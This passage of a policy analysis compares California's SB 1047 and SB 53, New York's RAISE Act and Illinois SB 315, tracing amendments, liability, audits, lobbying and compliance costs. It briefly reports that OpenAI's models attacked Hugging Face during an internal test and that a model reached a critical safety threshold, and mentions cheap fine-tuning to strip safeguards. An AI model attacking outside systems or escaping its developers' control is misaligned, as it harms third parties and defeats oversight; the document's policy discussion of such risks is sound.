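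Legal uncertainty could still have discouraged some harmless releases. A company earns little directly from giving a model away, so its lawyers might have advised against even a small legal risk. But few open models would have been affected at first. Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the most capable open models in the summer of 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well under half the threshold.

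SB 53 has neither duty. Its clause on securing model weights covers only "unreleased" weights, so a company is free to publish them. This is good for open research, but it leaves SB 53 with no minimum precaution against other people removing a published model's safeguards.

### Can a state force companies to discuss their risks?

SB 53 relies on requiring companies to publish information, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Since a 1985 Supreme Court decision about a lawyer's advertisements, courts have usually let states require businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell. Courts are more skeptical when a state requires a business to give its opinion on a controversial subject.

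California has lost two relevant cases. In August 2024, a federal appeals court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess and report the risk of children seeing harmful material on their services. The next month, the same court blocked parts of a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

Much of SB 53 seems safe from this objection. A model's release date and the languages it supports are plain facts. The summaries of catastrophic risk assessments are more vulnerable, because experts disagree about how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. California could answer that the act lets a company reach its own conclusions and concerns a product's safety, not its users' opinions. This is a good distinction, but a court might still decide that the state is demanding an opinion.

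SB 1047's duty of care was less exposed to a free-speech challenge because it mainly regulated what companies did, although a developer might have argued that publishing model weights is a form of speech. SB 53 relies on disclosure, which makes it easier for companies to obey but also easier to challenge. If a court struck down the requirement for risk summaries, the rest of the act could survive because the California Legislature made its provisions severable, but the public would lose some of the most useful information the act requires.

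### Three states' paperwork

Soon after SB 53 passed, the Reason Foundation warned that states were taking different approaches and that more state definitions would make compliance harder. Its main example was New York's original bill, which has since become much more like California's. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the three state laws nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. It reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a de facto national standard, which the company calls "reverse federalism".

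Some duplication remains. A large developer can probably publish one framework for all three states, but it has to send its confidential risk summaries and incident reports to a different agency in each. It must also renew its registration every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, pay a share of both states' administrative costs, and, starting in 2028, pay for the Illinois audit.

The states could reduce this burden by accepting one another's incident reports. Otherwise, the patchwork of state rules could grow. A Michigan bill described by the Reason Foundation would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, with no compute threshold.

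The Reason Foundation also worries that quarterly risk summaries could become a formality, because companies have to file them even when nothing has changed. This is a fair concern about the default schedule, but SB 53 lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule.

The costs look small for companies this large. California's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on SB 53. If New York spent the same amount and charged it equally to eight developers, each would pay $250,000 a year. If a developer also needed ten employees, at $300,000 each, to handle the paperwork for all three states, that would add $3 million a year, or 0.6% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.006% for one earning $50 billion. The New York and staffing figures are assumptions, but the real costs would have to be many times higher to threaten a large developer.

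Some observers cited by Brookings worry that companies will stay just below the compute or revenue thresholds to avoid the rules. At costs like these, a growing company would be unlikely to turn away customers to stay below $500 million in revenue. It would be more likely to keep a training run just under 10^26 operations, because it would give up very little by doing so.

### Supporters' replies and the evidence so far

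Supporters reply that the act affects few companies and that those companies already did most of what it requires. Brookings estimates that five to eight companies have the heavier duties, and says that much of the law codifies practices major developers already claimed to follow. This is a good answer on cost, but it weakens the case that the act improves safety, because the act cannot reduce risk by much if companies barely have to change what they do.

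More companies will probably cross the compute threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed it now, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of the later models may come from smaller companies well behind the frontier. The revenue test would still exempt those companies from the heavier duties, so the projected growth is more a reason to keep that test than to raise the compute threshold.

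SB 53 could also affect companies it does not cover. Brookings reports that some venture capitalists fear indirect compliance costs for the startups they fund, for example if large customers begin to expect startups to provide the documents the law requires of covered companies. Others see good governance as a sign that a startup is ready to grow.

It is hard to tell how much the act has affected innovation, partly because none of its annual reports has to cover compliance costs, companies leaving the state or open-weight releases. Legislators wanted better evidence about AI's dangers, but did not require the state to collect evidence about the law's drawbacks. The Department of Technology consults industry and the open-source community every year, but only about the act's definitions.

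The best sign that compliance is affordable, though an indirect one, is that OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 tougher after nearly eight months under it. A company struggling with the paperwork would be unlikely to do that. SB 53 exempts smaller companies from most of its duties, so the desire to burden smaller rivals, which sometimes leads large companies to favor regulation, is a weak explanation for the request.

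A company could not avoid SB 53 by moving its headquarters out of California. Crowell & Moring explains that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are available to users in those states, wherever it is based. If a big developer left California, taxes or housing costs would therefore be a more likely reason than SB 53. A clearer sign of harm would be a company selling a frontier model everywhere except in the states with these laws.

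A count of open-weight releases would also be weak evidence of SB 53's effect, since many open models fall far below its threshold. To attribute a decline to the act, a researcher would need to show that developers had stopped releasing open models above the threshold but kept releasing smaller ones. Even then, developers might have stopped because they feared helping competitors.

### When protecting research costs safety

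New York's university exemption shows how protecting innovation can conflict with safety. It frees universities from every duty in the act, including the duty to report critical safety incidents, as long as the work is academic research. If a university's frontier model escaped its researchers' control during such work and injured someone, the university would not have to tell the state. Empire AI is exempt whether or not its work is academic research, and it is one of the few academic projects that might someday have enough computing power to train a frontier model.

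The exemption spares researchers from writing frameworks and risk summaries, which could be a burden for a small academic team. But it gives up more safety than necessary. An incident report requires only a few facts, and a university would rarely, if ever, have to file one. New York could keep the rest of the exemption and still require universities and Empire AI to report critical safety incidents.

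## How did amendments change California's SB 1047, and did they serve its aims?

California legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between February and August 2024, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. The bill's aim stayed the same. When it passed, Wiener's office still presented it as protection against AI-enabled cyberattacks, weapons and "automated crime" in the press release *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The June amendments mostly served that aim by closing loopholes. The August amendments, many of which Anthropic had requested, made the bill easier to comply with but removed most of the state's power to punish carelessness before it caused harm.

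### Certifying a model before it exists

The version heard in April asked developers to decide, before training a large model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination". To do so, they had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as greatly helping someone make a biological weapon. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains that the developer had to certify this under penalty of perjury, which in California can bring up to four years in prison. The certificate went to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, which would also set safety standards and advise the attorney general on violations.

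A developer that made the determination was exempt from most of the bill's other duties. A developer that could not make it had to secure the model, follow the division's guidance, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk remained.

CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby, called the requirements "confusing and infeasible". It later objected that a developer had to judge a model's abilities before training it but could only test them afterward. This was a valid criticism of the certificate, but it overstated the problem with the bill, since a developer without a certificate could usually train its model under the stricter rules. The certificate's exemption from those rules was a bigger problem for safety, because the companies most confident in their models would face the least scrutiny, whether or not their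 confidence was justified.

### June: closing the loopholes

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1. In June, the Assembly's privacy committee proposed a long set of amendments, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains one by one. Several of them clearly strengthened the bill:

- They abolished the exemption, so every developer of a covered model had to write a protocol and assess the risks.
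- They closed a gap that could have let a developer copy its own model to other computers and claim that the copy was an exempt "derivative".
- They banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The earlier text told developers to "refrain" from releasing one, which the committee thought might only mean trying their best not to.

The committee also made outside audits mandatory. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before it could release a model. This requirement would have come fairly close to a licensing regime run by private auditors, although the committee said the bill did not create a state licensing regime. The final bill brought the first audits forward to 2026 but dropped the certificate, so an auditor could criticize a release but not block it. On balance, these changes weakened the bill, because an audit is most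 useful before a dangerous model is in use.

Two other June changes made little difference to safety. One limited the shutdown duty to copies of a model that the developer controlled, which were the only copies it could have shut down anyway. The other changed how much fine-tuning by somebody else ended the original developer's responsibility for a copy. The committee replaced the earlier threshold, more than 25% of the computing used for the original model, with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations.

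The committee doubted that the new threshold was set at the right level. It cited a leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens for training OpenAI's GPT-4, and OpenAI's guidance that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, are enough to start changing how a model behaves. That is about one token for every 65 million used in the original training. Someone removing a model's safeguards would stay far below either threshold.

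### Anthropic's alternative

In a July 23 letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it listed. The company agreed that AI developers lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. It mainly objected to pre-harm enforcement, which would have let the state sue a company over inadequate precautions before any harm occurred.

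Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what the right precautions were. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety policy and found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic called such policies "wet clay" and said that a new agency with no experience building frontier models might turn the wrong ones into rules.

The letter instead proposed requiring developers to publish a safety protocol, whose contents the state would not prescribe. Before any harm, the state would mostly make sure that companies published their protocols and told the truth about following them. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its protocol had fallen short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to it.

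Anthropic called the third part the core of its proposal. A court would not blame a laptop's manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on the laptop, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought developers owed the public a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. It added that this approach should appeal to people who doubted the risks, since they could skip the precautions "at their own peril". This point is weak, because most of the peril would fall on other people.

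Anthropic's proposal would still have allowed enforcement before harm occurred in three cases: if a company failed to publish or implement a protocol, if it made materially false statements about one, or if a catastrophic risk was imminent.

### Would liability come too late?

A lawsuit can compensate victims only if there is a plaintiff, a working court and a defendant who can pay. On the podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), released in April, Weil, a law professor, said that some harms are "practically non-compensable", either because nobody is left to sue or because the damages would be too large to collect. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, where the damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy.

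Suppose, for illustration, that a company is worth $20 billion and its model has a 1% chance of causing $400 billion in damage. A safeguard that halves that chance would prevent $2 billion in expected damage. But, as with fines, the company can lose no more than it is worth, so the safeguard saves it only $100 million in expected losses. If the company also expects a 50% chance of winning in court, that saving drops to $50 million. Liability would still give it reason to buy a $10 million safeguard, but not to delay a major release at a cost of $500 million.

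Liability works much better for smaller disasters. A company worth $20 billion can pay for $1 billion in damage, so it has the right incentive to prevent that damage, provided courts get the facts right. Anthropic's proposal was therefore well suited to disasters just above the bill's $500 million threshold but poorly suited to the worst ones, which were the main reason for the bill.

Weil accepts this limit and still favors liability. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024), he wrote that the bill fell short of its promise to protect public safety and that developers should be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm their models cause even if they were careful. In the Lawfare version, he also wanted developers to face consequences for smaller harms that suggest a catastrophe was reasonably likely. This would fix part of the problem, because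 a company would pay for near misses while it was still solvent and the courts still open.

Mandatory insurance could help too. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that it probably won't work without liability, since a company with nothing to fear from a lawsuit has little to insure. The United States uses both liability and insurance for nuclear power. Operators generally carry $500 million in insurance for each large plant and share a pool of roughly $16 billion for bigger accidents. Congress also lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission fine or close an unsafe plant that has never had an accident.

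The comparison with nuclear regulation favors enforcement before harm occurs, though nuclear regulators have decades of engineering standards to apply. Anthropic was right that AI had nothing similar in 2024, and its own policy has changed so often since then that a statute copying the 2024 version would now look badly dated. These are good reasons not to prescribe particular tests, but they don't justify making the state wait for a disaster before acting against a company that ignores an obvious danger.

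No state adopted Anthropic's liability clause, so its deterrent effect is unknown. The Hugging Face attack of 2026 shows one gap in the clause, which would not have made OpenAI pay anything because the attack was a serious warning but not a catastrophe.

### What changed in August

On August 15, the Assembly Appropriations Committee voted 11 to 3 to approve the bill with amendments that Wiener had accepted. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quotes him calling Anthropic's suggestions "very reasonable". The table compares what Anthropic requested with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) as passed, and gives an assessment of how the August changes affected the aim of preventing critical harm.

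| Provision | Anthropic's request | Final bill | Effect on the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Civil penalties before harm** | Only for a missing or ignored protocol, false statements, or imminent catastrophe | Only for an imminent risk or threat to public safety | Weakened |
| **Frontier Model Division** | Abolish it | No division; an existing agency takes over some of its work | Weakened |
| **Legal standard** | Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging "reasonable care" | "Reasonable care" in place of "reasonable assurance", with the protocol's quality as a factor | Slightly weakened |
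| **Public access** | Publish a redacted protocol | Redacted protocols and audit reports are public | Strengthened |
| **Perjury** | Remove it | No perjury penalty | Little changed |
| **Deleting a model as a remedy** | Allow secure storage instead | No mention of deletion, but courts can issue orders | Little changed |
| **Responsibility for fine-tuned models** | Passes to the new developer at $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Passes at 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million | Little changed |
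| **Uniform prices for computing and model access** | Remove them | No price rule | Unchanged, as prices had little to do with safety |
| **Identity checks on cloud customers** | Remove them | Checks remain | Unchanged |
| **Incident reports** | 15 days | 72 hours | Unchanged |
| **Whistleblowers** | Protect only reports of false statements or breaches of the protocol | Broad protection remains, with simpler rules for contractors | Little changed |

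Legislators limited penalties more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic's version would have let the state enforce the law against a company that ignored its own protocol but hurt nobody and created no imminent threat. In that case, the final bill ruled out the main civil penalty, leaving the attorney general to seek a court order. SB 53 is stricter on this point because it allows a penalty for breaking a published framework even if no harm follows.

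Once harm had occurred, the final bill was much tougher than either alternative. Any injury or property damage caused by a violation would have been enough for a penalty, even if the harm was not catastrophic. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $50 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages.

The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division, which removed the bill's specialist staff. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, says that the division's three most important jobs went to the Government Operations Agency: updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. His list omits reviewing developers' certifications and advising the attorney general. The attorney general would have received the companies'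 paperwork directly, without expert staff assigned to read it. Anthropic reasonably worried about an inexperienced agency, but prosecutors have even less experience with frontier models.

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" mattered less than it seems because the bill still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, even if the developer had behaved well. The change did shift the standard from what a developer could show about its model to how the developer behaved. A company that ran every known test and still could not tell whether its model was dangerous might have met the new standard but not the old one.

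The perjury penalty was also less important than the debate over it suggested, because perjury requires knowingly making a false statement. The amended bill instead required a senior officer to sign a yearly statement that included an assessment of the risk that the company's protocol would fail to prevent critical harm. This statement would have been especially useful to the state, but the first one was not due until 30 days after a model's release.

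The new $10 million threshold for fine-tuning seems to have introduced a mistake. The final text defines a fine-tuned "derivative" as a copy whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $500 is neither a derivative nor a new covered model, although cheap fine-tuning is the usual way to remove safeguards. The original developer might still have been responsible, because the bill also covered harms that the developer's own model "materially enabled", but a court would probably have had to decide.

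### Too weak or still unworkable?

In an August 21 letter to Newsom, signed by Amodei, Anthropic (2024) placed the amended bill "halfway" between the original and Anthropic's own proposal. The company judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It liked the mandatory protocols, the honesty requirement and the link between liability and the quality of a protocol. It still worried that auditors would have to decide what "reasonable care" meant, and that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred.

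That power was the best remaining part of the bill for anyone who thought liability would come too late. Calvin explains that under existing California law a court would grant such an order only against wrongful acts that threatened irreparable injury. This standard is hard to meet, which makes Anthropic's fear of overreach less convincing, but a model that could help start an epidemic would presumably meet it.

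Anthropic also warned in the letter that transparency alone could let companies declare "very weak" practices and face only public disapproval, and said the law needed "harder incentives" as well. That warning applies to SB 53, which requires transparency but has no rule making a developer liable for a catastrophe. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) gives this as a main difference between the two bills. Anthropic still endorsed SB 53, saying it had carefully considered the lessons of SB 1047.

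Other critics remained opposed. Shortly before the August amendments, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill "will not achieve its intended goals" and would hinder innovation. After the amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the bill had improved but still saw "substantial problems" with its design. Zeff emphasized the opposite concern, that the state would lose power to hold AI companies to account. Both complaints could be fair, because making a rule easier to follow does not ensure that it targets the right thing.

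### The veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he argued that the bill's provisions would not achieve its aim. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he said could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" because it did not account for how people used a model.

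Later events support the first half of this, since some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 fell below 10^26 operations. But these were general-purpose models from one of the world's leading developers, not the small, specialized ones Newsom had in mind. Newsom did not mention that a state agency could have updated SB 1047's compute threshold, though the agency could not have changed the $100 million cost test, which models also had to meet. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, then 10^25 cost about $10 million, so lowering the compute threshold that far would have brought in almost no new models.

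Newsom's argument that the law should consider how AI is used has held up badly. Rules based on use suit harms like a biased hiring decision, where the danger depends on the task, but they are much less suited to catastrophic risk, because a general chatbot that usually helps with homework could also help with a weapon. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before anyone had deployed them in the "high-risk environments" he wanted the law to consider.

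The two objections also conflict, since one implies that the bill covered too little and the other that it covered too much. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz doubts that Newsom meant the first, arguing that a bill with a lower threshold would have been even more likely to be vetoed. Newsom's signing of SB 53 a year later fits that suspicion, because that law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

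Newsom's request for more evidence was easier to defend, because the working group he convened produced a serious report and the delay was shorter than it might seem. SB 1047 would normally have taken effect in January 2025, but its main penalties applied only to violations from January 1, 2026, the day SB 53 came into force. Newsom also cited the US AI Safety Institute as a source of guidance on national security risks, but the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, dropping the word "safety".

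In his veto message, Newsom also set a standard for future legislation, writing that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". The law he signed a year later caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

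## What did amendments take out of and add to SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315?

Legislators removed outside audits from SB 53 and a ban on dangerous releases from the RAISE Act. The sponsors of Illinois SB 315 started from California's weakened text and added a yearly audit, but softened it within days. Most of the provisions removed from the bills would have let outsiders judge a company's safety work or made carelessness expensive, while most of the additions were paperwork requirements, some of them useful.

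### California: tougher in July, weaker in September

The California Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, when the bill dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute. Wiener added the transparency rules in July, after Newsom's working group had published its report. He was careful to distinguish the new version from SB 1047. He ended one social media message announcing it with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

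On July 16, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the bill tougher, with Wiener's agreement. The committee compared letting developers judge their own compliance to letting students grade their own exams. Under its amendments, an outside auditor would check every year whether each developer had followed its own safety protocol, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The committee also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. In the companies' favor, it exempted developers with annual revenue of $100 million or less, a figure Anthropic had used in its proposal for a transparency law.

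By September 5 the lower casualty number was still there, but much of the rest was gone.

| | After the July committee vote | September 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside audit** | Every year from 2030 | None |
| **Revenue test** | $100 million, with no duties below it | $500 million, with light duties below it |
| **Models covered** | A covered developer's foundation models in general | Only models above 10^26 operations |
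| **Who can update the definitions** | The attorney general, by regulation | The legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| **Maximum penalty** | $10 million | $1 million |
| **Incident reporting deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | The same |
| **Model crosses a danger threshold for the first time** | Developer must report it | No report |
| **Assessments of risk from internal use** | Public | Confidential summaries |
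| **Protected whistleblowers** | All employees, and contractors | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |

In hindsight, narrowing the range of models covered may have done the most damage. Under the July text, a company came under the bill once it trained one model above 10^26 operations, but its duties then extended to its other foundation models. It could exclude models that posed no material catastrophic risk from its safety protocol, but had to explain how it chose them. That version would have covered the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. The September version usefully spares companies from writing reports on small, harmless models, but legislators could have trimmed the July text to do that without exempting every model below the threshold.

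The removed reporting rules would also probably have required OpenAI to tell the state within 15 days of finding, in August 2026, that Astra had reached a critical safety threshold. The July definition of loss of control also included damage to property, and the deception clause did not yet require "materially increased catastrophic risk". With that wording, OpenAI would have had a much weaker case for not reporting the Hugging Face attack.

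Some of the September changes made the bill stricter. The July 8 text had required developers to write, implement and publish a protocol. The September text also required them to comply with it, review it every year and make no false statements about their compliance. It placed some duties on frontier developers with low revenue, whom the committee's $100 million test would have exempted. It also dropped a 30-day grace period that the committee had planned for minor violations.

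### Who asked for the September changes?

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed the narrowing to "opposition concerns" but did not say which group wanted each change. The San Francisco Public Press tried to find out for its investigation, *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the end-of-session rush, and his office later said it was "unable to answer". The Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

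Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about whistleblowers. The companies feared bad publicity and leaks of trade secrets. Wiener's spokesman acknowledged talks with the trade group TechNet and said that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Newsom was also involved. In a statement in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, Wiener thanked the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation".

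Gandhi defended the result as a balance between protecting the public and protecting trade secrets. Other early supporters were unhappy, including Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, who said that if this were the only AI safety law California ever passed, it would be "nowhere near good enough". The act does protect safety staff who warn of a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, so the Public Press goes too far in reporting that it protects no one who speaks up before harm occurs.

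The trade groups CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association were also dissatisfied. They wrote that a $1 million penalty was excessive for a possible paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to fix violations. They also complained that the bill exempted small developers of dangerous models, quoting the working group's own warning against thresholds based on company size. Safety advocates make the same criticism. The criticism is fair, but acting on it would have put more duties on startups, and the groups did not explain how to do that cheaply.

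SB 53 passed its final votes 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Given those margins, Wiener could probably have gotten a stronger bill through the legislature, but Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 after it also passed both houses comfortably. The September amendments make most sense as concessions to secure Newsom's signature. They also won over some companies. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Meta called the law "a positive step". Wiener described the bill to the Assembly committee as "light touch". In November 2025 he had no plans to update it, but he abandoned that position the following summer.

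### New York: what went before the governor saw the bill

When Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act, he said in his memo that AI labs needed to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. An amendment removed the third-party review and the whistleblower protections before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Bores explained that state labor law already covered most or all of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

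Other accounts put the cuts later. Cooley treats both provisions as part of the law Hochul signed in December. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says New York passed an audit requirement and then removed it after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". MultiState's version is more convincing because it includes the sponsor's explanation for one of the cuts. The California committee that added audits to SB 53 also seems to have been confused. It cited New York's audit as a precedent in July 2025, but its footnote links to an earlier print of the bill.

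If the audit requirement was dropped from the bill before June, Hochul did not remove it, and companies' pressure on her in the autumn cannot explain its loss. Earlier lobbying may still have contributed.

### New York: the governor's rewrite

Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the RAISE Act, which gave her a strong position. She opened negotiations with a proposal that copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), and reportedly threatened to veto the bill if legislators did not accept it. For a while, she treated the proposal as her best offer and legislators refused it.

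The Public Press reports that OpenAI and a political fund called Leading the Future both lobbied Hochul to bring the RAISE Act into line with California's SB 53. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put millions of dollars into the fund. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 only months before, but once California had enacted it, the same text was the mildest law that New York was likely to pass.

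Hochul may also have had her own reasons, such as sparing companies from two sets of rules. In her approval memorandum, which a New York governor can issue to comment on a bill when signing it, she raised concerns about the RAISE Act. Cooley reports that the memorandum made her signature conditional on lawmakers agreeing to amend the act in 2026. In public she was more enthusiastic, writing that New York was "setting the national standard for strong, sensible AI regulation", although most of that standard came from California.

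The sponsors' biggest loss was the ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty for repeat violations fell from $30 million to $3 million. The sponsors also lost the clause on distilled models and the test based on computing costs. They had preferred that test to one based on revenue because many AI companies have rich investors but little revenue.

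They did win some things back:

- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, where Hochul had proposed California's 15 days.
- A safety framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" risks. California's asks only how the developer "approaches" them.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will oversee the law.
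- Large developers must disclose their main owners and pay for the office's work.

City & State also reports that the 72 hours can start when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, which would be stricter than the wording from Hochul's office.

The new office could be the most valuable of these, because it can write regulations. The law specifically lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power. If New York's officials decide they need reports of incidents in which nobody is hurt, they may be able to require them without waiting for the legislature. They could not use this power to bring back the release ban.

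California's text also improved the New York bill in places. The version that passed in June did not require transparency reports for new models or confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. It also set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, about twice the new number.

Both sponsors presented the deal as a victory. State Senator Andrew Gounardes told City & State that they had passed "the strongest law in the country". That was arguable in December 2025. New York's law had the shorter deadline, the higher penalty for repeat violations and the office with rulemaking power, but California's protected whistleblowers and took effect a year sooner. Bores said, more modestly, that the negotiations had proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety" but a first step.

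### Illinois: how the audit survived

SB 315 began in January 2025 as a technical change to a lending law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. Illinois legislators often keep nearly empty bills like this one in reserve to fill late in a session. An earlier AI bill with the same name, Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), followed California's pattern more closely but never became law.

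On May 11, 2026, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment replacing the whole text of SB 315. This first *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) combined California's definitions and duties with New York's 72-hour deadline and a yearly audit. Eight days later she filed a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which kept the audit but changed its terms. The final act follows the second version on each point in the table.

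| | May 11 | May 19 |
|---|---|---|
| **First audits** | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
| **What the auditor looks for** | Any noncompliance | Whether the developer "substantially complied", and any material deviations |
| **Who can be an auditor** | Any third party | A competent third party with access to frontier safety experts and no financial interest in the developer |
| **Handling of documents** | No special limits | Developer can restrict note-taking and copying, and require review on its premises |
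| **What state officials can see on request** | The full report, except where federal law requires redactions | A report with the developer's redactions |
| **Deadline for publishing the report** | None | 30 days |

The sponsors accepted a year's delay and a more lenient test, and gave up the state's right to read nearly everything. The loss of access looks like the most serious concession, because officials who could read the whole report might have spotted a problem that the auditor had understated or the developer had been too quick to redact. In exchange, the audit became more credible, because the first version would have let a developer hire an auditing firm in which it owned shares.

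The May 19 amendment also made concessions outside the audit clause. It delayed the duty to publish a safety framework to 2028 and stated that a company that trains a model is not the developer of versions that unaffiliated companies make from it. California's trade groups had asked Wiener for a similar clarification in September 2025 but did not get it. Another clause let developers satisfy the Illinois act by following an equivalent federal standard, but only if that standard required comparable audits.

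TechNet still objected to the audit. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee on May 20 that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The objection would be stronger if auditors had to judge whether a model is safe. Checking whether a company ran the tests it promised leaves less room for opinion, although vague promises in the company's framework would make the audit more subjective.

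On May 27, another trade group, Chamber of Progress, urged lawmakers to oppose the bill (anintent, 2026). The group's partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, though partners don't necessarily agree with every letter it sends. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration also strongly opposed state laws on AI developers.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois SB 315, and their support was probably decisive. Legislators could hardly dismiss an audit as unworkable when two of the companies it would apply to were in favor. Only five senators, all Republicans, voted against the bill, and the House passed it unanimously (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The legislature finished its work by the end of May, more than a month before the Hugging Face attack, so the audit was not a reaction to that attack.

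The bill's supporters thought more was needed. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, called it "a huge step forward" but wanted a further step, in which outside evaluators would judge whether models were ready for release.

### Did copying spread California's gaps?

New York and Illinois both adopted California's compute threshold, revenue test and definition of a critical safety incident. California's legislators had narrowed that definition during a few days of hurried negotiation in early September 2025, so those negotiations also determined which incidents officials in New York and Illinois will hear about.

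Defenders of a common text can argue that it lowers costs and makes bills easier to pass. Lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 40% of the American AI market but only about 20% of the population, so together they come close to setting a national rule. That prospect appealed to OpenAI, and Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told Illinois senators in April 2026 that aligned state laws could "help create a de facto national direction of travel".

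The evidence that copying California's wording made passage possible is mixed. New York's legislature passed its own, stronger text and needed California's wording only to get Hochul's signature. Illinois departed from the common text on a point that the industry's trade groups disliked, and lost five votes. A state can evidently add a significant duty if the largest developers will accept it, as OpenAI and Anthropic accepted an audit of their own compliance. Nobody knows whether they would have accepted a ban on dangerous releases, because Illinois's sponsors did not include one in either May text.

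A common text does not have to be weak. Companies save money because the rules are the same in each state, and they would have saved nearly as much if all three states had used California's definitions from July 2025.

People who wanted stronger laws also used copying as a strategy. The Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53 before it worked on the Illinois bill, and what happened next fits Bores's idea of a first step fairly well. New York set a shorter deadline than California's and added an office and fees. Illinois took the deadline and the fees, then added an audit requirement. Each state's law was stricter than the last in some respects, although none of these additions lets anyone stop a release. A legislator in a fourth state could now borrow from all three.

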